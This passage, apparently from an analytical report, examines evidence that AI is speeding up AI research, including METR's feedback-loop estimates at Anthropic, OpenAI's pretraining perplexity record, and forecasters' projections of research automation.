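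Even if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI caused all of the increase, the feedback loop could still be well below the threshold. With the estimate of 9 per cent a point, each gain in capability leads to a second gain about 0.56 times as large as the first, then a third about 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on. Together, all the gains, including the first, add up to 2.3 times the first. If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, capabilities eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help, and then continue at that rate.

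A feedback loop half as strong as a self-sustaining one is therefore enough to double the pace of progress permanently. At 3 per cent a point, progress would eventually be about 1.2 times as fast. Above the threshold for self-sustaining feedback, the series has no finite sum, and the pace keeps rising even if the company stops adding people and computers.

The pace on the way to the new level can be misleading in both directions. If researchers adopt a much better tool all at once, they will have a burst of progress that partly fades. If they take years to learn how to use it, progress will speed up gradually, which could look like a feedback loop above the threshold. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell these cases apart, particularly when the estimates for that year range from 1.1 to 2.9.

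The staff polls hint that the loop has strengthened. A rise from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October would mean that researchers' productivity had tripled. If their models improved by less than about seven points over that period, productivity rose by more than 15 per cent per point. The two polls are far too rough to support this conclusion, and they cover labour rather than all research effort. But they show how quickly the 9 per cent figure could go out of date.

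A better test would follow one company through several model generations. It would compare how much each new model adds to research productivity with how many points it gains on the index, and subtract the effects of growth in staff and experimental compute. Anthropic has at least some of these data, and METR has seen some of the unpublished data.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the other striking series of 2026, a record of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards the ability to predict text as the source of the intelligence that later stages only put to use.

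The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the actual text a higher probability. On a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and 0.76 to a choice among 2.1.

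Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity. During that time, OpenAI made most of its progress in later stages of training and in models that reason at length, and reasoning does not lower perplexity. Pretraining could therefore have accelerated sevenfold while AI as a whole accelerated much less. Some of the acceleration in pretraining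 may reflect OpenAI's decision to work on it again.

The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the scores correct for this. That change would not explain a break in 2026, however. The test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

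Pretraining loss depends on computing power and data as well as on algorithms, so the record is not enough to determine how much AI contributed. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5, which suggests that size alone can matter a good deal. If OpenAI had gone back to training much larger models in 2026, log-perplexity would have dropped without AI doing any of the research. Ruling this out would require knowing each model's training compute, and measuring the core loop would also require knowing which improvements came from AI.

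In the post, Pachocki also writes that pretraining could conceivably see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as mathematics had. Researchers can score a pretraining method by its loss, much as a computer can check a proof, but scoring it on the largest models may take a very large training run.

### What forecasters expect

These results surprised some people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance. That would be a larger change than METR found at Anthropic, but 2029 is still three years away.

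Some forecasters now extrapolate from the acceleration. Benjamin Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's internal measures of automation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In May 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

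How fast AI progresses from here depends on whether the acceleration compounds, and today's data fit either case. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, to 4, 8 and then 16 times the old one, they will bring 28 years' worth.

Those who expect compounding can cite METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this finding significant. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR expected companies to keep adding computers. If it did, the finding is compatible with Tadepalli's view that computing power is a large part of the explanation.

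Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of computing power or money could end the acceleration. Local opposition is already slowing construction in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A loop above the threshold could continue through a slowdown in computing power, although it might lose some speed. But a loop at 9 per cent a point would lose most of the doubled pace, because it multiplies the growth in staff and computers.
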